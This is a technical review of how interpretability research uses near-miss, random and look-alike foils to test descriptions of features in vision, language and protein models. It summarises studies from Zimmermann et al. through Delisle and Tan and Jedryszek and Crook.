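### Two patches on one photograph

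Zimmermann and colleagues designed their 2021 test after reviewers and audiences commented on an earlier study, which had found photographs more helpful than synthetic images. A photograph shows what activates a unit along with things that merely accompany it, such as the dog's face around the eyes that the unit responds to. Supporters of feature visualizations held that synthetic images isolate the cause. If so, synthetic images should be more helpful than photographs when people have to predict how hiding part of an image affects the unit's activation.

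The researchers tested 18 channels of Inception V1, two from each of nine layers, with ten photographs per channel. The patch's sides are 40% as long as the photograph's, so it hides 16% of the area, and its colour is the average of the pixels it covers. The target is the copy with the highest activation, and the foil is the copy with the lowest. The worker also sees the uncovered photograph above them.

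The study involved 323 crowd workers and two experts, the paper's first authors. In each of five conditions, fifty workers who passed the quality checks judged 18 trials each. Four conditions provided reference images, which were nine synthetic images, nine strongly activating photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important region. The fifth condition had no reference images.

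Workers were right on 66% to 68% of trials with any kind of reference, and on 60% with none. Only the condition without references differed significantly from the others, so the expected advantage of synthetic images did not appear. The most surprising result is that workers did no better with blurred photographs than with ordinary ones, even though the blurred photographs directly indicate the region that drives the unit.

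The experts scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the workers, although they had designed the task and went through the same photographs several times. Carelessness among the workers therefore explains little of the low score.

The 60% accuracy without references shows that the two queries alone contain clues to the answer. To find these clues, Zimmermann and colleagues tested simple rules that don't use the references. One rule picks the copy whose patch hides less of the main object. Another picks the copy whose patch covers the flatter region, such as plain sky. Each was right on 63% of trials.

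The object rule may be more accurate than its 63% score suggests. Three of the authors applied it by hand, and the 63% averages their separate scores, with random choices on the 58 of 180 trials that had no clear main object. A majority vote of the three scores 70%, higher than the crowd's average in any condition. A rule that uses no information about the unit can therefore match people who have studied nine examples of what activates it.

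Workers may not have followed the object rule. Their answers agreed most, but only moderately, with a rule that uses a program to predict where people look.

Performance also varied a lot between units. Workers scored close to chance or just above it on most units, but a few were easy, including one that seemed to respond to a yellow-and-black pattern. Workers scored clearly below chance on one unit in an early layer, which suggests that they shared a wrong idea of what it responds to.

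### Why the scores were so much lower

In the laboratory, participants had scored about 90% with photographs when the foils were minimal. The crowd version of that experiment is a fairer comparison because it used the same kind of worker and nine of the same 18 channels. It had 130 workers for each kind of reference.

| References | Minimal foil | Same photograph, two patches |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 84% (d′ 1.4) | 66–67% (d′ 0.6) |
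| Synthetic images | 65% (d′ 0.5) | 67–68% (d′ 0.6–0.7) |
| None | Near 50%, in the laboratory | 60% (d′ 0.4) |

The gain over having no references is more informative than the scores themselves. Photographs added about 1.4 to d′ with minimal foils but less than 0.3 with patches, a loss of more than four-fifths of their benefit. Synthetic images added about 0.5 with minimal foils and about 0.3 with patches, a loss of about half.

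If workers understood the unit only shallowly, that would explain this pattern well. Photographs make it easy to see what kind of scene activates a unit. Knowing the scene is enough to reject a minimal foil, but it doesn't help when both queries show the same scene. Synthetic images reveal less about the scene, so workers who see them have less of this advantage to lose. However, the estimates are noisy, and the patch test also dropped the contrast panel, which had helped workers reject the minimal foils.

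Smaller differences in activation could produce much of the same drop in score. A patch leaves 84% of the photograph visible, so the activation gap may be much smaller than with a minimal foil. If the evidence for a query rises in proportion to its activation, a gap 44% as large would lower a score from 84% to 67%.

Accuracy tended to rise with the gap in activation between the two copies, more clearly in one branch of the network than in the other. But a patch that removes most of the activation has probably hidden the main object, so the object rule would also do well on those trials. If accuracy rises just as steeply for workers who saw no references, the trend is not evidence that anyone understood the unit.

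The patch may also be too crude to isolate what activates the unit, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge. If the unit responds to a texture that covers a whole animal, no single patch can remove it, and both copies will still activate the unit, which can make the trial too hard. If the unit responds to an eye, the patch may also hide the nose. A judge who wrongly thinks the unit responds to the nose will then still choose correctly, which can make the trial too easy. Testing patches of several sizes and shapes on trials with equal activation gaps would separate this problem from the effect of the activation gap.

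The low scores are more surprising because any two copies share at least 68% of the picture, and shared noise should make the choice easier.

### When a patch lands on the background

Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, used patches to test a new kind of synthetic image. Any picture is a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position. Their method, MACO, fixes each wave's strength at its average in natural photographs and adjusts only the positions until the picture strongly activates the unit. This prevents the fine, repetitive patterns that make many synthetic images hard to interpret.

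The study tested 19 units from the output layers of two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, and a vision transformer (ViT). Each output unit stands for a class, such as peacock, broccoli or hot dog. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which describes the same study, cautions against the neuron-by-neuron testing used in the 2021 study. But output units already have names, so these are the units people least need explained.

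In a pilot study with 42 people, Fel and colleagues placed the patches as Zimmermann and colleagues had done. Participants who saw no visualizations were right on 83% of trials. The patch that left the activation highest had often landed on the background. For example, one copy of an image hid part of a peacock and the other hid some grass, so people could guess which patch mattered without knowing anything about the network.

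For the main study, Fel and colleagues left the foil's patch where it was and moved the target's patch to cover either an object of another class in the same photograph or a different part of the same object. If the patch covers a fence beside the peacock, a participant only has to recognize a peacock in the visualization, so category alone is again enough to answer. If it covers another part of the peacock, the participant has to know which part matters. The overall score depends on the proportion of each placement, so it would be better to report a separate score for each.

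Fel and colleagues recruited 191 people for the main study and gave each 57 trials. One group saw MACO images, another saw MACO images with a mask that fades the unimportant parts, a third saw images made by the older method from the 2021 study, and a control group saw none. The researchers excluded 17 people who scored significantly below chance. If all 191 had guessed, only about six would have scored that low, so some of the 17 had probably misread the question or consistently followed a wrong idea. Excluding them raises the average score and would bias the comparison if most of them came from one group.

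Fel and colleagues analysed the odds of a right answer, which is the number of right answers for each wrong one.

| Comparison | Difference in log-odds | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|
| MACO without mask, against no images | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| MACO with mask, against no images | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| MACO without mask, against the older method | 0.66 | 1.9 |
| MACO with mask, against the older method | 0.43 | 1.5 |
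| Older method, against no images (by subtraction) | 0.26, not significant | 1.3 |
| ResNet50, against ViT | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| VGG16, against ViT | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| ResNet50, against VGG16 | 0.13, p = 0.056 | 1.1 |

By these ratios, a person who would be right 60% of the time with no images would be right about 66% of the time with the older method, 75% with masked MACO images and 79% with unmasked ones. The two MACO conditions did not differ significantly.

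Fel and colleagues' study and the 2021 study give fairly similar estimates of how much the older method's images help, but only the 2021 result was statistically significant. In the 2021 study, the benefit was a rise from 60% to 67%, or 0.30 in log-odds. Fel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the older method does not help people understand deeper networks.

The result for ViT is harder to interpret because the statistical model assumes that the networks differ by the same amount in all four groups, including the control group, which had no explanation. The difference may therefore come from the foils. Each network determines where its own patches go, and the resulting pairs may have been harder to guess for ViT. Because of the same assumption, the analysis does not show whether MACO helps with ViT in particular. A model that allowed the benefit to vary between networks fitted almost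 equally well.

Scores from other versions of this test can be very different. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) compared its own visualizations with others on ResNet50, using 42 participants and a protocol based on the two earlier studies. VITAL's visualizations are synthetic images that produce activations inside the network similar to those produced by real photographs.

| Synthetic images | Four output units | Nine inner units |
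|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | Not applicable |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Older method | 90.5% | 87.3% |

People who saw images from the older method were right about 87% of the time on inner units, compared with 67% or 68% in 2021. The network, the units and the photographs all changed, so the higher score may not mean that the images became more useful. Görgün and colleagues report no score for people without visualizations. If the patches often landed on the background, that score could be above 80%, as it was in the MACO pilot. This problem affects the comparison between methods less than the absolute scores, but the comparison rests on few answers. The percentages for output units are consistent with 42 answers per method, which would mean that MACO beat the older method by one answer.

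### Rewritten texts and edited scenes

Experimenters can now use language models to rewrite a text and image editors to remove a named object, instead of only covering parts of an image with grey squares. Recent studies have mostly used such edits to test a feature's label by measuring the feature's activation instead of asking a judge to predict it.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, studied latents that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary web text. Researchers often call these reasoning features. But reasoning texts also contain stock phrases such as "wait" and "let's break down", and a latent might respond only to those.

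The researchers took the 100 strongest candidates in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each candidate, they found the tokens that activated it most and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of the candidates became significantly more active. This range includes small effects and uses the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens. In the 14 combinations of the main analysis, 23% to 66% of candidates showed a large effect.

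Ma and colleagues then examined 248 candidate latents that had not reacted to the inserted tokens. They used Gemini 3 Pro to propose what each latent responded to and to search for counterexamples to the label "reasoning". These were either texts without reasoning that activated the latent to more than half of its maximum, or paraphrases of reasoning texts that activated it to less than 5% of the maximum. The search ran for up to ten rounds. None of the 248 latents qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and 236 were classed with high confidence as responding to something else.

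The paraphrases would make good near-miss foils in a forced-choice test, with the original text as the target. A judge who thinks the latent detects reasoning would find reasoning in both texts and have to guess, while a judge who has noticed the phrase "let's break down" could pick the original. Such a latent might therefore get a high interpretability score even though the study refutes its label, because people may still be able to understand it.

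The search is a demanding test, because a writer with ten attempts may find a few exceptions to almost any description. Those exceptions don't show how often the description fails on ordinary text. Running the same search on latents whose meaning is well established would show how many accurate labels pass. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single latents chosen by this kind of comparison, since information about reasoning could be spread over many latents.

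In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) label units of vision models automatically, then check some of the labels by instructing an image editor to remove the labelled object from a photograph and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. When the editor removed a volcano from one photograph and a steam train from another, the activations of the units with those labels fell almost to zero. This is good evidence for those two labels, but other edits went wrong.

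In a larger study, *From Activation to Specificity*, Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to the human brain. They tested 260 visual concepts, using a model that predicts how strongly each small part of the visual cortex will respond to an image. They generated images of each concept, such as a human face. For some of these images, a language model proposed ten edits that remove or replace the concept, and another model checked that the concept was gone. Golbari and colleagues also made images of related concepts, so the test combined near-miss foils with look-alikes.

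More than 70% of the regions selected for strong activation alone failed the combined test. For the 50 highest-ranked concepts, the average predicted response of such regions was 2.76, and it fell by only 0.44 when the concept was edited out of the images.

Part of this result comes from Golbari and colleagues' strict scoring rule, which compares each image with whichever edited copy activates the region most. If ten edits are equally good and their results differ only by noise, the highest will be about 1.5 standard deviations above their average, so a region with a real but modest preference can fail. Also scoring against the average edit would show how much the rule contributes. The responses to edited images are also predictions, because nobody saw those images in the scanner.

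### Edits that change more than one thing

A near-miss foil is useful only if the activation falls because the intended part of the input has changed. But an edited input may be unlike anything in the network's training data, and its activations may then be poor evidence of how the feature behaves on ordinary inputs.

Zimmermann and colleagues checked whether patching itself disrupted the network by comparing its five most likely classes before and after patching. The two lists overlapped for 97.8% of images. This suggests that patching rarely disrupted the network's overall output, but the lists can overlap even if the tested unit behaves very differently. A more direct check is to compare the unit's activation on the target with its activation on the uncovered photograph. If a patch in a harmless place barely changes the activation, the mere presence of a patch is not disrupting the unit.

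Generated edits can fail in less visible ways. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that the editor sometimes left part of the object in place or altered something unrelated. It also sometimes changed the image's resolution, which could artificially lower the activation. They conclude that someone has to inspect the edits by hand. Without that check, a small fall in activation could mean that the label is wrong or that the editor failed to remove the object, and a large fall could come from the change in resolution.

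Both queries in the patch test contain a patch, so any effect the patch has regardless of its position largely cancels when we compare them. The effects of editing don't cancel this way when we compare an untouched photograph with an edited one. We can correct for this by editing the target too, using the same program to remove something of similar size that should not matter, and by saving both images at the same resolution.

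A successful edit can raise a neuron's activation, because some neurons are activated by the absence of a concept. *What is Missing?* (2026) studies such neurons. If a neuron is active when a scene contains no people, removing a person will raise its activation. Experimenters should therefore choose the target and the foil by their measured activations, not by which copy still contains the object.

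Inserting words raises similar problems. Three tokens inserted at random into a news story can produce text that no one would write. Ma and colleagues partly addressed this by also inserting tokens together with the words that usually precede them. Their paraphrases are a more natural test, but they change vocabulary, sentence structure and style at once, so it is hard to tell which change stopped the latent from activating.

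### Attention to detail

A judge can understand a feature and still miss the difference between the queries. This probably didn't matter much in the 2021 study, where the patches were large and workers had to answer all four practice trials in a block correctly before they could start. It matters more when the foil differs from the target by one word in a long text, or by a small object that an editor has removed neatly.

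An experimenter can measure this problem by choosing a feature whose trigger is known and telling some judges what it is. If judges who know that a latent responds to "wait" choose correctly only 85% of the time, the missing 15 points reflect the difficulty of spotting the word, not a poor explanation. Marking the edited region in both queries would also help, but it may give the answer away. A judge who sees that one copy has lost a face and the other a piece of wall is more likely to make the same guess that spoiled the MACO pilot. A group without references therefore needs to see the marks too.

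Near-miss foils also test only part of understanding a unit. Someone may know that hiding a dog's head lowers a unit's activation but not know that the unit responds just as strongly to cats. Every trial starts from an input that activates the unit, so a perfect score doesn't show whether the person would wrongly expect other inputs to activate it. In the study of reasoning latents, the paraphrases alone could not have revealed this error, so Ma and colleagues also needed new texts that contained no reasoning.

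## Random and look-alike foils for features of language and protein models

Most experimenters draw foils for a language model's latent at random, because the latent is inactive on nearly every text. Few of these foils resemble the texts that activate the latent, so even a judge with a vague description can reject most of them.

### A vague description against two sets of foils

Suppose a latent is active only on texts that contain the word "plaintiff", and a language model describes it as "legal language". One judge relies on this description and accepts any text that sounds legal. A second judge has the correct description. Both see 50 activating texts, 50 random inactive texts and 50 inactive texts about law.

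| Description | Accepts, of 50 activating | Accepts, of 50 random | Accepts, of 50 legal | Accuracy, random foils | Accuracy, legal foils |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Legal language" | 48 | 1 | 45 | 97% | 53% |
| "The word 'plaintiff'" | 47 | 0 | 2 | 97% | 95% |

The random foils give both descriptions the same score because only one of the 50 is about law.

The difference matters to anyone who uses the description to predict when the latent will be active. Suppose that 2,000 of every 100,000 texts are legal, and that the latent is active on 100 of these and on no other texts. The first judge would accept 96 of those 100, but also 1,710 of the other 1,900 legal texts. Only about one in nineteen accepted texts would activate the latent, despite the score of 97%.

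Paulo and colleagues raise this problem themselves. Most of the latents they study are active in less than 0.1% of their dataset. Random foils can't show whether such a latent responds to a word everywhere or only in certain contexts, because the word seldom appears in them. They expect the problem to grow as autoencoders get larger and their latents more specific. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) sets a stricter standard, under which a neuron must activate on "all and only" the texts that refer to the described concept. Random foils hardly test whether the neuron activates only on those texts.

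### How detection and fuzzing choose their foils

Automated scoring of descriptions began with single neurons. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced simulation scoring, in which a language model reads the description and predicts the activation on every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Researchers usually compute it on a mixture of top-activating and random texts. Paulo and colleagues note that this mixture biases the score but makes it less noisy when researchers can score only a few texts. OpenAI warns in its summary of the neuron study that even high-scoring explanations could fail on unfamiliar texts, since they describe only a correlation.

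Detection takes less compute. The judge gets the description and five texts in random order, and marks each text 1 if it thinks the text activates the latent and 0 if not. The activating texts come in equal numbers from all ten deciles of the latent's activation range, and the inactive ones are random. The judge doesn't have to say which token activates the latent, so a description that captures only the general context can score well.

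In fuzzing, the judge decides whether the marked tokens in each text fit the description, so the score is more sensitive to the choice of token and less sensitive to context than in detection. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, a latent described as "verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The judge could match the word "is" to the description when it was marked, but without the marks it also accepted texts where the latent was inactive, because nearly any text contains such a verb.

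An earlier version of fuzzing had much harder foils. In a 2024 blog post, the research group EleutherAI described taking 70 activating texts for each latent, marking the right tokens in 50 and randomly chosen wrong tokens in the other 20. The foils therefore also activated the latent, and only their marks were wrong. The scoring model "utterly" failed to recognize them, and the researchers suspected that the task was too hard for it. In the later paper, the foils are non-activating texts. For a latent that responds to web links, the scoring model only has to check whether the marked words are part of a link, and the description scored 0.97 on fuzzing. The same description scored 0.19 on simulation, which requires predicting the part of the link where the latent is active.

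Random foils may also favour broad descriptions over narrow ones. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions scored higher when the model writing them saw examples from the whole activation range, not only the strongest. For one latent, the strongest examples produced "the concept of a buffer", which scored 0.74 on detection. Examples from the whole range produced a broader description that also covered cushions, "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and it scored 0.93. The broader description is probably right, but random foils would barely have lowered its score if it were wrong, because few of them mention any of these things. Extremely vague descriptions do score poorly against random foils. For a food-related latent, a description that could have fitted almost any text scored 0.54, compared with 0.89 for one that mentioned food.

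The choice of foils could also affect comparisons between autoencoder designs. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov et al., 2025) uses detection and fuzzing to show that its design produces more interpretable latents. Those latents also respond to a narrower set of tokens, and in the paper's data such latents tend to score higher. With random foils, a latent that responds to one token is about the easiest kind to describe, so part of the design's advantage may come from the test.

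### Foils from neighbouring latents

EleutherAI also tried look-alike foils. Each latent has a decoder direction, the direction it adds to the rebuilt activations when it is active. The researchers found the ten latents with the decoder directions most similar to that of the latent under test, and used the ten strongest examples of each as foils. Balanced accuracy on detection fell from over 80% to about chance, then rose again as they took foils from more distant neighbours.

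They caution that similar latents are often active on the same text, and they didn't remove such texts. Some of the foils may therefore have activated the latent being tested, and the judge would have been right to accept those.

We can work out how much this contamination matters. Let c be the share of foils that actually activate the latent, and suppose that the judge treats them like any other activating text. Then, for balanced accuracy and for the AUROC,

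measured score − 0.5 = (1 − c) × (score on clean foils − 0.5)

If the measured score was 55%, the score on clean foils could have been 80% only if five in six of the foils activated the latent. If the measured score was exactly 50%, every foil would have had to activate it. Such contamination is therefore unlikely to explain so large a drop by itself, and the descriptions were probably too broad. Contamination could easily explain a smaller drop, since a score of 80% falls to 65% when half the foils are contaminated.

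### The same descriptions against both kinds of foil

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) scored the same descriptions against random foils and look-alikes, and required both kinds to be inactive. Their main subject is a flaw in autoencoder training. In many language models, a few extremely large values make most of the variation in a layer lie along a single direction. A standard autoencoder uses some of its latents to rebuild that direction, and these latents differ from one training run to the next. Delisle and Tan's remedy, called bypass, removes the direction before training and adds it back afterwards.

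They tested two groups of latents from each autoencoder. The "top" group contains the 100 latents whose removal most harms the language model's predictions, and the control group contains 100 chosen at random. Each latent had up to 50 activating texts, 50 random inactive texts, and up to 50 inactive texts that activated another latent with a similar decoder direction. Two language models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, took turns, with one writing the descriptions and the other judging.

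The tables give the average AUROC for each group. The first number in each cell is for the standard autoencoder and the second is for bypass. In the first table, Qwen wrote the descriptions and Mistral judged.

| Model | Top, random foils | Top, look-alikes | Control, random foils | Control, look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.470 / 0.727 | 0.411 / 0.633 | 0.753 / 0.757 | 0.677 / 0.679 |
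| Pythia-160M | 0.566 / 0.737 | 0.539 / 0.618 | 0.723 / 0.737 | 0.641 / 0.657 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.551 / 0.732 | 0.475 / 0.621 | 0.773 / 0.755 | 0.668 / 0.646 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.568 / 0.757 | 0.527 / 0.636 | 0.812 / 0.799 | 0.700 / 0.694 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.521 / 0.722 | 0.509 / 0.629 | 0.789 / 0.818 | 0.670 / 0.705 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.835 / 0.742 | 0.780 / 0.599 | 0.819 / 0.805 | 0.675 / 0.665 |
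| Gemma-2-2B | 0.800 / 0.760 | 0.679 / 0.623 | 0.832 / 0.806 | 0.708 / 0.695 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.761 / 0.768 | 0.620 / 0.602 | 0.833 / 0.801 | 0.675 / 0.680 |

In the second, Mistral wrote the descriptions and Qwen judged.

| Model | Top, random foils | Top, look-alikes | Control, random foils | Control, look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.665 / 0.715 | 0.629 / 0.619 | 0.714 / 0.720 | 0.672 / 0.648 |
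| Pythia-160M | 0.626 / 0.708 | 0.589 / 0.615 | 0.704 / 0.704 | 0.638 / 0.661 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.669 / 0.743 | 0.554 / 0.631 | 0.734 / 0.755 | 0.665 / 0.663 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.645 / 0.737 | 0.594 / 0.608 | 0.791 / 0.766 | 0.713 / 0.684 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.586 / 0.699 | 0.625 / 0.621 | 0.764 / 0.779 | 0.673 / 0.700 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.831 / 0.733 | 0.779 / 0.581 | 0.783 / 0.772 | 0.691 / 0.689 |
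| Gemma-2-2B | 0.789 / 0.751 | 0.684 / 0.629 | 0.786 / 0.757 | 0.705 / 0.705 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.728 / 0.757 | 0.626 / 0.629 | 0.777 / 0.746 | 0.675 / 0.666 |

Look-alike foils lowered 63 of the 64 scores. The exception is the standard top group for Qwen-2.5-7B in the second table, whose score rose from 0.586 to 0.625. The control groups' average fell from 0.77 to 0.68.

The top and control groups swapped order in only three of 32 comparisons, all in the second table (Gemma-2-2B with the standard autoencoder, and Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-9B with bypass). In each of these, the top group had led by 0.011 or less against random foils, which is well within sampling error.

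The choice of foil matters more for the comparison between standard and bypass autoencoders, where six of 32 comparisons reversed. Delisle and Tan report in their main text that bypass raises the top group's score against random foils in GPT-2, the three Pythia models and Qwen-2.5-7B, whichever model writes the descriptions. The average gain across these five models was 0.20 against random foils and 0.14 against look-alikes when Qwen wrote the descriptions, and 0.08 and 0.02 when Mistral did. With Mistral's descriptions, GPT-2's gain of 0.05 and Qwen-2.5-7B's gain of 0.11 were both statistically significant against random foils, but both became very small losses against look-alikes. Bypass probably makes the top latents easier to describe, but how much easier depends heavily on the foil and on the pair of models.

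The standard top group for Llama-3.1-8B lost only about 0.05, much less than its control group did. Delisle and Tan found that the latents that reconstruct the dominant direction in this model are active almost only on the marker that begins every text. This may explain the small drop, because a description such as "the start of a text" would work about equally well against any foil.

Comparisons between language models need more caution, because each model's look-alikes come from its own autoencoder. In the first table's standard control groups, Gemma-2-9B drops from first place against random foils to a tie for fourth against look-alikes, while GPT-2 rises from seventh to third. But Gemma-2-9B's autoencoder has 14,336 latents and GPT-2's has 3,072. The larger autoencoder may contain closer neighbours, which would make harder foils.

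### Networks with random weights

A latent can also pass a test with random foils when the network has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights and found that their latents could have scores "surprisingly similar" to those of latents from a fully trained model. The study used scoring methods from Bills and colleagues and from Paulo and colleagues, which normally choose inactive texts at random.

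This result makes sense if many of the latents activate on single tokens. A network with random weights still responds differently to different tokens, so an autoencoder can find a latent for the word "plaintiff". The description "the word 'plaintiff'" would be correct and score well, even though the latent shows nothing about what a network learns in training.

Paulo and colleagues instead tested an autoencoder with random weights on a trained language model. The median detection score was 0.54, compared with 0.74 for a trained autoencoder and 0.51 for descriptions assigned at random. Random foils can therefore reveal that an autoencoder is untrained, even if they fail to reveal that a network is untrained.

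Look-alikes might not solve this problem and could make it worse. If a latent is active on every occurrence of "plaintiff", no inactive text contains the word, so its look-alikes are easy to reject. A latent in a trained network that is active on "plaintiff" only in appeal cases has much harder look-alikes and may score lower. Testing directly whether a latent depends on context is more useful here. EleutherAI put a latent's activating token among 19 random tokens and checked whether the latent was still active. A substantial share of the latents in GPT-2's earlier layers stayed active without their original context.

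### Intruders in a protein model

Protein models offer a clear example of the same shortcut because their alphabet is small. A protein is a chain of residues, each one of twenty amino acids. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Piotr Jedryszek and Oliver Crook tested 141 latents with 5,640 intruder trials. Each trial contained five windows of 33 residues, with some residues marked. Four windows were centred on places where the tested latent was most active, and the intruder was centred on a place where another latent was most active. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also saw each protein's name and notes on nearby parts of the protein.

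Jedryszek and Crook compared Claude with three simple rules that looked only at the marked residues.

| Judge or rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.3% |
| Pick the window with the most unusual mix of residues | 36.3% |
| The same, with residues grouped into nine chemical classes | 35.1% |
| Pick the window that lacks the most common residue | 32.6% |

The first rule did slightly but significantly better than Claude. Of the 17 latents that passed the test with Claude as judge, 16 also passed with this rule. A latent could therefore pass simply because it was usually active on the same amino acid, whatever the surrounding structure or function.

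In 150 trials, the intruder's most common marked residue happened to match that of the genuine windows. Claude was right on 15.3% of these trials, no better than guessing, compared with 34.6% on the other trials for the same latents. The prompt's instruction to start from the identity of the amino acid probably contributed to this gap. Claude could do the basic task when allowed enough tokens. On 20 latents known to follow one amino acid, it scored 97% with a limit of 512 tokens per answer, but 17% with a limit of 16.

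Jedryszek and Crook conclude that a test of whether latents respond to biological context should use intruders with the same amino acids as the genuine windows, which would make them look-alike foils.

Many of the latents do seem to depend on context. The researchers had a language model describe each of the 17 and checked the descriptions against protein databases. The descriptions named the right amino acid every time, and the context held up in 11 of the 16 cases the researchers could test. The choice of background matters in these checks for the same reason that the choice of foil does. One latent was active on the histidine of a three-residue sequence found in kinases, a family of enzymes. This sequence was 114 times as common among the histidines that activated the latent as among histidines in general, but the figure would have been 4,516 compared with residues of every kind. For a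 latent described as active on glycine in loops, the enrichment fell from 1.85 to 1.13 when the researchers limited the comparison to other glycines.

### Marks and contaminated intruders

The intruder needs marked residues too, and Jedryszek and Crook copied a full pattern of marks for it from another of the latent's own windows. A program given only the positions of the marks then found the intruder 20.4% of the time. If they had matched only the number of marks and placed them at random, the program would have found it 80.4% of the time, because the genuine windows have a marked residue at the centre, where the activation peaks, and the intruder usually would not.

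The intruder sometimes still had an unusual number of marks, because the copied pattern could come from a different activation decile. Claude scored 48% on the 898 trials where this number stood out and 32% on the rest. This clue added about three points to its overall accuracy.

In 329 trials (5.8%), the latent was also active somewhere in the intruder window. Claude scored 38.3% on these contaminated trials and 34.0% on the clean ones, a difference that is not significant. Claude probably did no worse on the contaminated trials because it was looking at the marked residues, while the latent was often active on others in the window. A judge who considered the whole window might have been affected more.

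The overall contamination rate is a poor guide to individual latents because contamination was concentrated in the latents that are active most often. One of these had contaminated intruders in 22 of its 24 trials. It would have passed if only its two clean trials were counted, but two trials are too few to judge by.

### When random foils are hard

Random foils are not always easy, as Jedryszek and Crook show with simulation scoring. They tested a simulator that predicts full activation on every residue of a latent's preferred amino acid, based only on that preference. Of the 17 latents they tried it on, ten are active on only a small fraction of the residues of their preferred amino acid, while seven respond to it much more generally.

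| Latents | Correlation, random windows only | Correlation, five top and five random windows |
|---|---|---|
| Ten that depend on context | 0.08 (median) | 0.47 (median), from 0.21 to 0.75 |
| Seven that respond more generally | 0.68 (median) | From 0.52 to 0.96 |

For the first group, adding top-activating windows raised the median score of an incomplete description from 0.08 to 0.47. For comparison, GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons score 0.15 on average with a mixture of top and random texts. In the top windows, the simulator gets credit for naming the amino acid, and there are few places where the amino acid is present but the latent is inactive.

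The random windows are a hard test here because proteins are built from only twenty amino acids. A random window of 64 residues contains each of them about three times on average, so it has many look-alikes for any description that names an amino acid. A random text of similar length rarely contains the word "plaintiff", because the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens.

### When a look-alike is unfair

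A look-alike can be so similar to the activating examples that a correct description fails to distinguish them. One of the protein latents responds to tryptophan. Jedryszek and Crook count a latent as active when it reaches 60% of its maximum, and by this rule it is active on 98% of tryptophans. The remaining 2% would supply the matched intruders. But practically every tryptophan takes the latent above 30% of its maximum, so these intruders would be weakly activating examples, with hardly any true look-alikes among them. A judge who accepted them would have understood the latent correctly. Matched intruders suit latents that are inactive on most instances of their preferred amino acid.

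In other cases the latent itself is inconsistent. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 activating texts for each latent, asked it to write ten more like them, and measured how many of the new texts activated the latent. Most latents did well, but of 1,347 with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

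Human raters compared 62 of the imitations that had failed to activate a latent with the latent's real examples, and called 79% of them "indistinguishable". They said the same of 83% of 24 imitations that did activate the latent. If the failed imitations serve as foils, no judge can reject them reliably, however good the description.

Choosing foils through neighbouring latents may select texts that fit a latent's description but don't activate it. Tian and colleagues describe a known problem called feature absorption, in which a latent for mathematics fails to activate on algebra because a more specific algebra latent activates instead. An algebra text then qualifies as a look-alike foil for the mathematics latent, because it activates a similar latent but not that one. "Mathematics" is a reasonable description of the latent, but it also fits the algebra text, so it will fail to separate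 this foil from texts that do activate the latent.

Indistinguishable foils have the same effect on the AUROC as contaminated ones, so the earlier formula applies. If about a third of Delisle and Tan's look-alikes were indistinguishable from activating texts, and the rest were no harder than random ones, that would account for the whole drop in their control groups' average score. Nobody has asked people to rate those foils, so we don't know how much of the drop comes from vague descriptions.

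Whether the lower score is unfair depends on its use. Someone who wants to detect harmful requests with a latent needs to know that it misses some, even if nobody can say why, but those misses should not count against the description when the aim is to judge how well it is written. A person who has seen the activating texts can help to find the cause of the misses. If that person can reject the foils but a judge with only the description can't, the description is missing something. If neither can, either the latent or the foils are probably erratic.

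### Contrast examples for writing descriptions

Inactive texts can also help a model write a better description. Paulo and colleagues showed their describing model 40 activating texts and no inactive ones. If all 40 are legal documents, they provide little basis for choosing "the word 'plaintiff'" over "legal language". A few legal documents that don't activate the latent would rule out the broader description. EleutherAI proposed using neighbouring latents in this way, and *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) uses contrast examples to improve descriptions.

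Texts used to write a description can't also serve as foils for scoring it, because the model could write a description that excludes only those texts. Even if the texts are different, taking the examples and foils from the same neighbouring latents would make the test easier than using unfamiliar look-alikes.

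## Replacing the human judge with a machine

Testing a feature against several kinds of foil multiplies the number of answers needed, and human answers are already the main expense of these tests. In 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly seven thousand units would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. Because people also tire, the user study in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) covered only two features of a vision autoencoder. Participants studied both features and marked where they expected each to be active in ten images, five of them random, which took 25 minutes on average.

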